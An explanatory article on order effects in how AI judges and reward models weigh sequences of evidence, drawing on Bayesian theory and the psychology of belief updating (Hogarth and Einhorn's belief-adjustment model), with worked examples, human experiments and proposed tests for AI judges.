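# Order effects when AI judges and reward models assess long sequences of evidence

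## AI judges, reward models and what counts as an order effect

An AI judge is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that scores, compares or makes decisions about the material in its prompt. Developers train a reward model to give a response or transcript a numerical score, which they use to train other models or to pick the best of several outputs. A transcript is the ordered record of a conversation, or of an agent's steps, tool calls and results. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a computer or the web.

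AI judges and reward models read text in an order that is often arbitrary. For example, a search tool may return one document before another, or a script may put answer A above answer B. An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by rearranging evidence whose order carries no information. Order effects make benchmark results, and the training of any model that learns from the scores, depend partly on arbitrary order.

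### Forms of judging

Developers began using language models as judges largely because human preference data is expensive. The basic method, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, is to give a model judging instructions, a user's question and two answers, much as one would brief a human labeller. The book's example, the judge prompt from the 2023 chat-model benchmark MT-Bench, already includes the instruction "Avoid any position biases". Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate or option because of the slot it occupies.

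Comparing two answers is only one form of judging. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes this pairwise form from pointwise judging, which scores one item alone, and listwise judging, which handles a whole set. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds multiple-choice selection and written critiques. Rubric-based judging replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria and a yes-or-no verdict on each. It has spread to benchmarks for instruction following, research replication and medical chat, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and developers also use the separate verdicts as training rewards. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the formula for one criterion:

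r = w if the judge outputs "True", and r = 0 otherwise,

where w is the weight of the criterion. The expected reward is therefore w times the judge's probability of "True". If swapping two documents in the prompt raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the same response earns 0.1w more on average.

The classic reward model outputs a single number instead of text. As Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, developers build one by adding a layer to a pretrained language model, and often train it on pairs of responses with a known winner. The usual training objective assumes that response A beats response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Because the model scores each response separately, the order of the candidates can't affect their scores, but the order of material within a response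 or transcript still can. Pan, Liang and Lin also count prompted judges as a generative type of reward model, so the distinction between reward models and AI judges is loose.

Some reward models give one score at the end, and others keep a running score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that running scores can cover reasoning steps, tool calls or dialogue turns. In Pan and colleagues' notation, a step's score depends only on the query and the text up to the end of that step, so later evidence cannot affect it. Step-by-step judging gives an updated judgment after each piece of evidence, while end-of-sequence judging gives one judgment after all the evidence.

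### Primacy and recency

The standard terms for the direction of an order effect come from psychology, where it is called primacy when earlier evidence counts for more in the final judgment and recency when later evidence does. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, cite a well-known example of primacy: people tend to think better of someone whose description begins with good traits and ends with bad ones than of someone described in the reverse order. In studies of causal learning, experimenters often show participants a cause that seems to produce an effect during the first half of a session and to prevent it during the second, so that the evidence cancels out. A positive final judgment then indicates primacy, and a negative one indicates recency. Researchers have found both effects, though they are usually modest.

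Primacy and recency here refer to how much weight early and late evidence gets, which is separate from how well it is remembered. In an earlier study by Rottman and Zhang, participants who learned over a longer period remembered all the events well but still showed hints of a shift towards the later ones. A language model might likewise quote an early passage accurately but give it little weight in the verdict. The best-known psychological account of this weighting is Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the model's prediction of recency when pieces of evidence conflict.

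### The Bayesian standard

Calling an order effect an error requires a standard for what the verdict should have been. Bayes' rule, probability theory's rule for revising a belief given evidence, provides that standard. In its odds form, the new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

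Suppose a judge must decide whether an agent's bug fix works, and starts from even odds. The test suite passes (likelihood ratio 4), a reviewer approves the code (ratio 3), and a run on another machine fails (ratio 1/6). All three results concern the same version of the code and are independent given whether the fix works. The final odds are 1 × 4 × 3 × 1/6 = 2, a probability of 0.67. The table shows the probability the judge should assign after each result, in all six orders.

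| Order of likelihood ratios | After one piece | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 4, 1/6, 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3, 4, 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1/6, 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/6, 4, 3 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/6, 3, 4 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The intermediate beliefs appropriately range from 0.14 to 0.92, since a running score should follow the evidence so far. Only the final entries are comparable across orders. The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because multiplication becomes addition. The terms have the same sum in any order: 1.386 + 1.099 − 1.792 = 0.693.

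Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, proves that updating by Bayes' rule on two pieces of evidence gives the same distribution in either order, because both orders equal a single update on the product of the two. Independence simplifies the calculation, but the result does not require it. If one tester copied another's report, whichever report the judge reads second adds nothing, and the total is the same. Order does matter under some other update rules. Jacobs mentions Jeffrey's rule, a way of handling uncertain evidence, and notes that some cognitive scientists have moved to quantum probability because human judgment depends on order. That dependence is a reason to doubt that Bayes' rule describes how people reason, but a much weaker reason to accept two different grades for the same evidence.

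A small departure from the rule can produce a large order effect. Suppose a judge shrinks its existing log-odds by a fifth before adding each new piece of evidence. It ends at a probability of 0.49 if the ratios arrive in the order 4, 3, 1/6, and at 0.75 if they arrive in reverse. This is a recency effect, because later evidence counts for more. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* derives the same pattern for people who underweight their prior beliefs, and tests for it by comparing sequences that put the evidence for the true answer early with sequences that put it late.

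### Exchangeability and the martingale tests

Statisticians call observations exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable, so their order carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a 100-patient trial of a headache drug, whose results mean the same thing in any patient order.

They also ran an early formal check of language models against this standard, using the martingale property, a condition that any forecaster treating its data as exchangeable has to meet. Suppose a model has 50 coin flips in its prompt and goes on to generate more flips of its own. The invented flips hold no new information about the coin. Averaged over many such continuations, then, the forecast for the next flip and the forecast for a much later flip must agree:

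p(next flip is heads | first 50 flips) = p(k-th flip from now is heads | first 50 flips).

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. When the continuations were 25 flips long, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures were more frequent at 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. When the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

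These models are several generations old, and none was tested as a judge. The test is also indirect, because a failure shows that the model does not treat its data as exchangeable, but not how far or in which direction shuffling the evidence would move a verdict. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative result but dispute how much it matters. They put the worked examples for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into 16 random orders. The probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the right answer varied with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the model's top choice usually stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but reordering eight worked examples before an exam question is a gentler test than reordering a long file of conflicting evidence.

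Later work has brought the martingale idea closer to judgment. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's belief before and after reasoning, and tests whether the prior belief predicts the direction of the change. A Bayesian's prior should not predict it, and the paper calls such predictability belief entrenchment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the exchangeability assumption and requires only that a model's belief not drift systematically as it conditions on its own earlier answers.

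### When order should matter

If an agent deletes a file and then restores it, the file is still there at the end, but if the agent restores the file first and then deletes it, the file is gone. A judge that gave both transcripts the same verdict would be wrong, even though they contain the same two steps.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that the ideal Bayesian prediction is the same under any reordering of the examples, but notes that the proof relies on the examples being independent draws from a common source. Without that assumption, order may carry information. In *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), Chlon, Karim and Awada study support-or-refute verdicts on sets of evidence and exclude tasks where the meaning depends on the order.

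A fix for order effects can remove information the model needs. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* reports an experiment that reset the position numbers within each example given to Qwen2.5-7B, without changing the text or the model's weights. This removed the model's usual signal of which example came first. On a task where the order was arbitrary, the variation across orderings fell about 21-fold and the model's prediction loss barely rose. But the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66 on a task where the first example had a special role.

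Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Shuffling the trials appropriately left predictions unchanged where the trials were independent, and changed them where a participant's earlier responses had determined the order. Some evaluators, by contrast, pay too little attention to sequence. Pan and colleagues describe reward models that learn to classify each reasoning step separately and may then give high scores to later steps that build on a mistaken start.

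Real transcripts mix arbitrary order with order that matters. An agent fixing a bug may open four files, edit one of them and run the tests. It could have opened the files in any order, but it matters that the tests passed after the edit and not before it. Shuffling the whole transcript would therefore not be a test of bias. An experimenter has to move only the pieces that could equally well have come in another order.

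Favouring later evidence can be sensible because, as Rottman and Zhang point out, recent events are often a better guide to the future in a changing world. But if each report in a file is dated, the judge can still identify and favour the newer ones after the file is shuffled, so the order on the page is arbitrary.

Some papers use "recency bias" to mean a preference for newer material, which is different from recency as an order effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled one of two answers as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. The labels biased the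 judges, but the answers stayed in the same positions, so the result is not evidence that the judges give more weight to later text.

### What can be reordered

Experiments on order in AI judging move one of four things, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

In the most familiar experiment, researchers swap the order of the candidates in a comparison and count how often the judge picks the same slot both times. This is the swap-flip rate. A preference for the first slot is different from primacy, though the two are easy to confuse. Position bias helps whichever candidate is in the favoured slot. Primacy gives extra weight to early evidence, whether good or bad, so a judge with strong primacy could give an especially low score to a transcript that opens with a blunder.

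Within a single record, researchers can also reorder pieces of evidence such as witness statements, retrieved passages or the results of tools that ran in parallel. The worked example above is of this type, which is the closest match to the psychologists' experiments.

A third possibility is to change the order in which a judge assesses separate items. If a model grades twenty essays in one conversation, the mark for the seventh may depend on whether the sixth was very good or very bad.

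Finally, the options in a rubric also have an order. A judge that picks a score from a written list of levels is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models tend to be biased toward scores at particular positions in the list. One attraction of rubrics is that the judge doesn't have to compare two answers directly, but the list of scores can still introduce position bias.

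## The belief-adjustment model of how people update in sequence

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model to explain why some experiments on order find primacy, others find recency, and others find no effect. In the model, the effect of order depends on how often people have to give a judgment, how much evidence there is, and how hard it is to process.

The basic process is anchoring and adjustment. A person starts from a current opinion, the anchor, and adjusts it up or down in response to the next piece of evidence. The adjusted opinion then becomes the anchor for the following piece.

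### The step-by-step equation

For step-by-step judging, the model has a single equation:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R].

S_k is the person's degree of belief after k pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_0 is the starting belief. The term s(x_k) is how strong the person judges the k-th piece to be, R is the reference point for measuring that strength, and the weight w_k sets the size of the adjustment. Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012), in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, give the same equation when they compare the model with their own.

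The reference point, R, depends on how people encode the evidence. In evaluation, they treat each piece as counting for or against a claim, so R = 0 and evidence strengths run from −1 to +1. For example, a juror may take an alibi as a point against guilt. In estimation, people place each piece on the same 0-to-1 scale as the belief itself, and R is the current belief, S_(k−1). For example, someone judging how friendly a new colleague is may move their belief part of the way towards each new impression, producing a kind of moving average. Trueblood and Busemeyer call these the adding and averaging versions of the model, and in their earlier work the adding version accounted for order effects better.

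The weight depends on the current belief and on the direction of the evidence:

w_k = αS_(k−1) if s(x_k) ≤ R (negative evidence),

w_k = β(1 − S_(k−1)) if s(x_k) > R (positive evidence).

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence. Someone with α = 0 ignores negative evidence.

These weights produce the contrast effect. If α = 1, evidence of strength −0.6 lowers a belief of 0.8 by 0.48 but lowers a belief of 0.2 by 0.12. Positive evidence raises a low belief more than a high one, because the low belief has more room to rise. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues likewise say in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the larger the anchor, the greater the impact of a given piece of disconfirming information.

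A contrast effect is not always a mistake, because Bayes' rule can produce one too. Under that rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 takes a belief from 0.80 to 0.50, but from 0.20 only to 0.06. The rule and the belief-adjustment model differ most clearly near certainty. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence takes a belief of 0.99 only to 0.96, whereas in the model the drop keeps growing as the belief rises. A belief of 1 would fall to 0.4 after evidence of strength −0.6. This may be a weakness of the model, since Trueblood and Busemeyer report that the adding version made incorrect predictions about jury tasks with irrefutable evidence.

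### A worked example

Suppose a juror starts at 0.5, with α = β = 1, and evaluates a witness who supports guilt (+0.6) and an equally strong alibi (−0.6).

| Order | Start | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, then alibi | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Alibi, then witness | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

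The final belief leans toward whichever piece of evidence comes last, which is a recency effect. The alibi has more effect after the witness because the witness has raised the belief that the alibi reduces.

The size of the gap follows from the equation. Let p be the strength of the positive piece and n the size of the negative one. The final beliefs are:

Good then bad: S_0(1 − αn) + βp(1 − αn) − βpS_0(1 − αn)

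Bad then good: S_0(1 − αn) + βp − βpS_0(1 − αn)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves βp − βp(1 − αn), so

gap = αβpn.

In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The starting belief cancels out, so the gap is the same for a juror who begins at 0.1 as for one who begins at 0.9. The gap grows with the strength of either piece of evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* likewise reports larger recency effects when the conflicting pieces were further apart in subjective value. The recency effects persisted even when participants received training in the task.

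Grouping similar evidence together widens the gap between the two orders. Two good pieces of strength 0.6 leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the original distance to 1, so together they act like one piece of strength 0.84. Two good pieces followed by two bad ones put the juror at 0.15, and the reverse order gives 0.85. If the same four pieces alternate between good and bad, the final belief differs by only 0.42 depending on which kind comes first.

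Order has no effect when all the evidence points one way. Each positive piece multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by (1 − βp), and each negative piece multiplies the belief by (1 − αn), so pieces of the same kind give the same result in any order. Order matters only when positive and negative pieces are mixed. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this to auditors, for whom the model predicts no order effect when the evidence is all positive or all negative.

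That result holds for evaluation but not for estimation. If someone starts at 0.5 and estimates a quality from two impressions, 0.9 and 0.6, again with α = β = 1, the order matters. When 0.9 comes first, the belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.63, because 0.6 is below the new anchor. When 0.6 comes first, the belief rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. The later impression counts for more even though both are above the starting point. The model's prediction can therefore depend on whether an experimenter asks people to weigh evidence for a claim or to rate something on a scale.

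### One judgment at the end

For end-of-sequence judging, the model has people make one adjustment for the whole set:

S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, …, x_k) − R].

Here s(x_1, …, x_k) is the combined strength of the evidence, such as a weighted average. This equation does not produce an order effect on its own. A juror who weighs +0.6 and −0.6 equally gets an average of zero and stays at 0.5, whichever comes first. Primacy arises if the first piece helps set the anchor and the person then adjusts too little for later evidence.

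People asked for a single judgment at the end may still update privately after each piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore distinguish when the experimenter asks for a judgment (the response mode) from how people reach it (the process). If people update as they go, the step-by-step equation applies and the prediction changes from primacy to recency.

### Predictions for different tasks

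Hogarth and Einhorn combined these processes into a table of predictions. The version below covers mixed evidence, in which some pieces are positive and others negative.

| Length of series | Task | When people judge | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | After each piece | Recency | The contrast effect operates at every update |
| Short | Simple | At the end | Primacy | Early evidence sets the anchor, and one adjustment for the rest falls short |
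| Short | Complex | After each piece | Recency | The contrast effect operates at every update |
| Short | Complex | At the end | Recency | Combining everything at once is too demanding, so people update as they read |
| Long | Simple or complex | Either | Pull towards primacy | People become less sensitive to new evidence as the series goes on |

*Examining the Effects of Presentation Patterns, Orders, and Information Types* (Almilia, Hartono and colleagues, 2013) describes a short series as having up to 12 pieces of evidence. *Belief Adjustment Model with self-review debiaser presentation patterns on investment decision making* (Maliu, Almilia and Wulanditya, 2020) puts the start of a long series at 17, which leaves a gap from 13 to 16. A task is simple if each piece is a single item and people are reasonably familiar with the work, and complex if there is a lot of information to process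 or the material is unfamiliar.

Hogarth and Einhorn base their prediction for complex tasks with one final judgment on the limits of memory and attention. They argue that combining many items demands so much of both that people rely on what is easiest to recall, usually what they read last, and then update step by step even though nobody has asked them to (summarised in Qiao and Lagnado, 2025, *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*).

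For long series, the model predicts primacy in both response modes. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* (Kóbor, Kardos and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a "force toward primacy", which is more accurate than a flat prediction of primacy because the contrast effect still favours late evidence, although falling sensitivity works against it.

In the two-piece example, suppose the juror's sensitivity to the second piece is a fraction c of the sensitivity to the first. The juror's belief then ends at 0.8 − 0.48c when the witness comes first and at 0.2 + 0.48c when the alibi does. If c is 0.5, these values are 0.56 and 0.44, which is a primacy effect. Order makes no difference when c = 0.625, with recency above that value and primacy below it. The direction of the order effect therefore depends on how fast attention declines, not only on the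 length of the series.

### Step-by-step experiments

Step-by-step recency with mixed evidence is the best supported of these predictions. Trueblood and Busemeyer recount a 1998 experiment by Bergus and colleagues, in which 315 physicians judged the probability that a woman had an infection. The physicians saw her medical history and physical examination, which pointed towards infection, and her laboratory results, which pointed away from it. Their average estimates were:

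| Order | Start | After the first set | After the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory results | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Laboratory results, then history and examination | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

These averages fit the contrast effect fairly well. The laboratory results lowered the estimate by 0.27 from 0.78 and by 0.23 from 0.67, about 34–35% of the existing belief each time. The history and examination raised it by 33% of the remaining distance to 1 when they came first and 27% when they came second. With strengths of that size, the formula gives a gap of around 0.1, and the observed gap was 0.08.

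Trueblood and Busemeyer found a larger gap among 113 students who read ten everyday scenarios. In one, the students estimated how likely a school cafeteria was to start serving healthier food, given that parents had lobbied for it (a present cause) and that the food budget had not grown (an absent cause). Across all scenarios, their average estimate began at 0.40. It ended at 0.47 when the absent cause came last and at 0.60 when the present cause came last.

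The researchers prefer a different explanation of these results. In their model, which borrows its mathematics from quantum theory, people take up a different point of view to think about each piece of evidence, and taking up the same points of view in a different order gives a different result. The theory doesn't require the brain to be a quantum system. In an earlier jury experiment with 291 participants and eight combinations of evidence order and strength, the quantum model fitted the judgments better than either version of the belief-adjustment model, with the same number of free parameters.

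The quantum model is more flexible, though. Trueblood and Busemeyer note that it can produce either primacy or recency, depending on its parameters. In the student experiment they fitted two parameters to four averages, so the close fit is not strong evidence for the theory. The belief-adjustment equation in its evaluation form can produce only recency in such a task, so primacy in the students' judgments would have proved it wrong.

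Accounting researchers have tested the model more than most researchers have, because auditors and investors receive good and bad news in sequence. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) wrote that the model implies strong recency in finance when information conflicts and no order effect when it is consistent. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews the accounting literature. Almilia and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison of four theories, including a version of Bayesian inference, in which only the belief-adjustment model matched both the direction and the size of auditors' revisions.

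Almilia and colleagues tested the model using the share price of a fictional company. Participants received good news followed by bad, or the reverse, and revised the price either after each item or once at the end. The step-by-step group showed recency, as the model predicts. However, the sample was small, with 43 participants across four conditions.

### Judging at the end

The predictions for end-of-sequence judging have fared worse. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose murder convictions the Court of Appeal quashed in 2003. The case included four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some participants read the prosecution's evidence first, and others read the defence's first. They gave a probability of guilt and a verdict either after every piece or after each set of four.

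When people judged after every piece of evidence, their final estimates of the probability of guilt averaged 0.67 if the prosecution came last and 0.48 if the defence did. Their verdicts also depended on the order. People who judged after each complete set showed no significant order effect on either measure. By Hogarth and Einhorn's criteria, this was a complex task with a short series, so the model predicts recency in both groups. The second group also gave an interim judgment between the two sets, so even if they treated each set as one large piece of evidence, the contrast effect should still have appeared.

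Qiao and Lagnado then ran a mixed version with 95 people and analysed data from 93. Participants judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The average final probability of guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on people processing the later evidence step by step. A small effect is still possible, because the difference was in the direction of recency.

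One explanation is Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, in which jurors who wait until the end try to build a coherent account of what happened and fit each fact in where it belongs. The order in which the two sides present their cases should then matter little. But jurors can also leave out facts that do not fit their story, so a judgment can be free of order effects and still be poor. In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, people who judged by set and heard the defence last gave an average probability of 0.50, compared with a Bayesian prediction of 0.63.

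The researchers calculated that prediction from each participant's previous probability of guilt and two new estimates. At each stage, participants said how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if innocent. People who judged piece by piece stayed close to these predictions at every stage, although they were also the ones who showed recency.

This is puzzling at first, because Bayes' rule does not depend on order. People may have rated the same evidence as stronger or weaker depending on what they had already read, which would partly explain the result. Small errors at each stage could also have accumulated, since each prediction started from the participant's last actual judgment. If the ratings did shift, the equation misplaces the bias, because it treats s(x_k) as fixed and puts the order effect in the weight.

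The study does not show that order never affects judgments made at the end. Qiao and Lagnado cite experiments that did find recency in end-of-sequence judgments, and suggest that their own case may not have been demanding enough to make people switch to updating as they read. They also kept the order within each set fixed, so they could not have detected whether it mattered which prosecution witness came first. Results from older courtroom studies are also mixed. In some, jurors favoured the side that presented first, and in others the side that presented last.

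### Long series

The model predicts primacy most broadly for long series, but several investment experiments have not found it. *Testing the effect of belief adjustment model and overconfidence* (2017) reports recency in both short and long series when participants judged step by step. When they judged at the end, recency appeared only in the short series. Maliu and colleagues cite another 2017 experiment that found recency or no order effect in long series.

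Maliu and colleagues tested 124 accounting students. Half read 18 items about a company and half read six. The students gave a judgment after each item and a final one after reviewing all the information. Order effects remained in the short series but not in the long one. Because every student did the review, the experiment cannot show how much of this difference was due to the review and how much to the length of the series.

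Kóbor and colleagues studied a longer series of outcomes in a gambling task. Participants pumped up virtual balloons for points and lost a balloon's points if it burst. In the first experiment, the first five or ten of 30 balloons were unusually lucky or unlucky. Both early and recent outcomes influenced later risk-taking, but doubling the length of the early run made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, people with an unlucky start made about 1.5 fewer pumps per balloon in the next phase than those with an ordinary start, and the difference faded in the second half.

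The early losses had a lasting influence, as the model would predict, but people also adapted more than a simple primacy effect would allow. This is a weak test of the model because the odds had changed after the early balloons, so giving recent outcomes more weight was sensible. Kóbor and colleagues also acknowledge that the task does not fit neatly into the model's categories.

### Evidence that changes meaning

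Experiments with military officers show why the direction of an order effect can be hard to predict even in a short series. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested Patriot air-defence officers on simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, presenting the same information in a different order changed how the officers identified aircraft and whether they decided to engage them. Adelman and Bresnick considered this consistent with the theory.

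Later work with Patriot crews also found primacy. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, concludes that earlier evidence dominates if people can explain away the latest information, and that otherwise the later evidence does. Experienced officers, working alone or in pairs, interpreted the same facts differently when the order changed.

Suppose an aircraft gives a friendly identification signal and then leaves the safe flight corridor. An officer who already believes it is friendly might attribute the change of course to damage or bad weather. An officer who sees the aircraft outside the corridor first might read the later signal as a trick. In each case, the first fact changes how the officer interprets the second. The belief-adjustment equation has no term for this, because it gives each piece of evidence the same strength wherever it appears. The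 contrast effect works in the opposite direction, making contrary evidence more damaging to a strong belief.

### The weighted Bayesian model

Another way to describe order effects is to start from Bayes' rule and allow people to give the wrong weight to what they already believe:

log-odds(new) = ω1 × log-odds(old) + ω2 × log-likelihood ratio.

When both weights equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. The weight ω2 makes a person more or less responsive to all new evidence, and does not produce an order effect on its own. The weight ω1 applies again at every step, so its effect on old evidence builds up. Starting from even odds, and writing λ for each log-likelihood ratio, the result after n pieces is

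ω2 × (λ_n + ω1λ_(n−1) + ω1²λ_(n−2) + …).

If ω1 is below 1, older evidence counts for less, which produces recency. With ω1 = 0.88, the first of eight pieces counts for 41% as much as the last. If ω1 is above 1, older evidence counts for more, which produces primacy. With ω1 = 1.1, the first of eight pieces counts for almost twice as much as the last. The belief-adjustment model needs separate assumptions about processing or attention to produce primacy, whereas ω1 alone can produce either effect.

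Ashinoff and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, designed an experiment to measure this weight. Participants saw two boxes of beads, one mostly blue and the other mostly green. The computer secretly chose one box and drew eight beads from it, one at a time. Participants estimated the probability of each box before the first bead and again after every draw, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. They always knew the bead ratio, which was 90:10, 60:40 or 51:49.

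The researchers arranged the sequences in mirrored pairs. Most of the beads that matched the true box came early in one sequence and late in the other. The beads stayed on the screen in the order they were drawn, so participants are unlikely to have forgotten the early ones.

Suppose a person sees five beads of the majority colour and three of the other drawn from a 60:40 box, and updates with the weights the researchers used in their simulations, ω1 = 0.88 and ω2 = 0.51. If the five majority beads come first, the model predicts a final probability of 0.50 for the true box. If they come last, it predicts 0.63. The Bayesian answer is 0.69 in either order. The low ω2 makes the person too cautious in both orders, and the low ω1 causes the difference between them.

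As predicted, the 151 people in the first study gave higher final estimates for the true box when the supporting beads came late, and the difference grew as the sequences became more lopsided. The difference also tended to be larger for people with a lower ω1. The second study confirmed the main results. However, some participants had an ω1 above 1, meaning they overweighted their earlier beliefs, so the average recency effect does not describe everyone.

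Participants also updated more on beads that contradicted their current belief than on beads that supported it. This resembles Hogarth and Einhorn's contrast effect, but on the log-odds scale. When ω1 is below 1, each update first moves the old belief towards even odds and then adds the new evidence. The move towards even odds adds to the effect of contrary evidence and partly cancels the effect of supporting evidence.

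The two models are therefore hard to tell apart when good and bad evidence conflict, but they differ when all the evidence points the same way.

| Evidence | Belief-adjustment model (evaluation, step by step) | Weighted Bayesian model with ω1 below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive and one negative piece | Recency | Recency |
| Two positive pieces of unequal strength | No order effect | Higher final belief if the stronger piece comes last |
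| Many positive pieces of equal strength | Belief approaches 1 | Belief levels off below 1 |

Suppose that two pieces of supporting evidence have log-likelihood ratios of 2 and 0.5, and that ω1 = 0.8 and ω2 = 1. Starting from even odds, the weighted Bayesian model gives a final probability of 0.89 if the stronger piece comes first and 0.92 if it comes last. The difference is small, so an experiment would need many judgments to detect it. Almilia and colleagues cite studies from 1988 and 1990 that found no recency effect with consistent evidence. This seems to favour Hogarth and Einhorn's model, although the weighted Bayesian model also predicts no effect if the pieces were about equally strong.

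The levelling-off is easier to observe. With the weights from the bead simulation, someone who drew only majority-colour beads from a 60:40 box would never become more than 85% confident, whereas a Bayesian would reach 96% after eight beads.

Psychologists disagree about why people discount their earlier beliefs. Some earlier theories treated discounting as a faulty shortcut, in which people neglect background information in favor of vivid new evidence. Discounting could also be sensible when the world changes, although the hidden box in this experiment stayed the same throughout each sequence. Ashinoff and colleagues found initial support for a third explanation, that people have only an imprecise sense of what they believed a moment ago and so reasonably give it less weight. As this account predicts, how much people discounted was related to how variable their answers were.

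## What the model predicts for AI judges, and how to test it

Hogarth and Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model for people, but each of its variables has a counterpart that an experimenter can control in an AI judge.

For an AI judge, response mode is the choice between giving one verdict at the end and keeping a running score. If the judge gives all its scores in one conversation, it can see its earlier scores as well as the evidence so far. An experimenter can instead send a new request each time, containing only the previous score and the next item. This is closer to the belief-adjustment equation, in which the old belief summarizes everything before it. Sarnoff, an economist at Princeton, calls this condition prior sufficiency, and found that people violate it because they process the evidence in aggregate. If each new request contains all the evidence so far but none of the earlier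 scores, the last request is the same as a request for a single verdict, so comparing the two can't reveal an effect of response mode.

Asking an AI judge for interim scores may change the order effect being tested. The psychologist Glautier replicated the finding that asking people for causal judgments during a sequence can turn primacy into strong recency.

For an AI judge, an item's complexity is the amount of reading needed to tell which conclusion it supports. "All 212 tests passed" needs almost none, but a 3,000-word log with one important error needs a lot. Hogarth and Einhorn also counted unfamiliar material as complex, but familiarity is hard to measure in a language model because outsiders seldom know what its training data contained. Complex items also tend to be longer, so an experimenter can pad the simple items with neutral text to separate the effect of complexity from that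 of prompt length.

For an AI judge, the length of a series is measured in items rather than words. The accounting studies' limits of 12 items for a short series and 17 for a long one come from studies of people, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for a language model. A test could use series of 4, 12, 24 and 48 items and look for the length at which the order effect changes direction.

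### The sign of the effect

The order effect, D, is the difference between two final scores for the same evidence:

D = score(good then bad) − score(bad then good).

Evidence is "good" if it raises the score. D is positive for primacy and negative for recency. The juror in the earlier example ended at 0.32 when the evidence for guilt came first and at 0.68 when it came last, so D = 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36. If all the evidence points the same way, D is the score with the most favourable item first minus the score with the least favourable item first.

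### Five predictions

1. When a judge keeps a running score over a short series of mixed evidence, later items count for more (D is negative), and the effect grows with the strength of the conflicting items. A D of zero or above would refute this, as would an effect that does not grow when the items are stronger.
2. When all the items in a short series agree, order makes no difference (D is zero). A consistent shift in either direction would refute this.
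3. When a judge gives one verdict on a short, simple set of mixed evidence, early items count for more (D is positive). A D of zero or below would refute this.
4. When a judge gives one verdict on a short, complex set of mixed evidence, later items count for more (D is negative). A D of zero or above would refute this.
5. As a series of mixed evidence gets longer, the effect moves towards primacy in both response modes (D rises). A D that stays level or falls as items are added would refute this.

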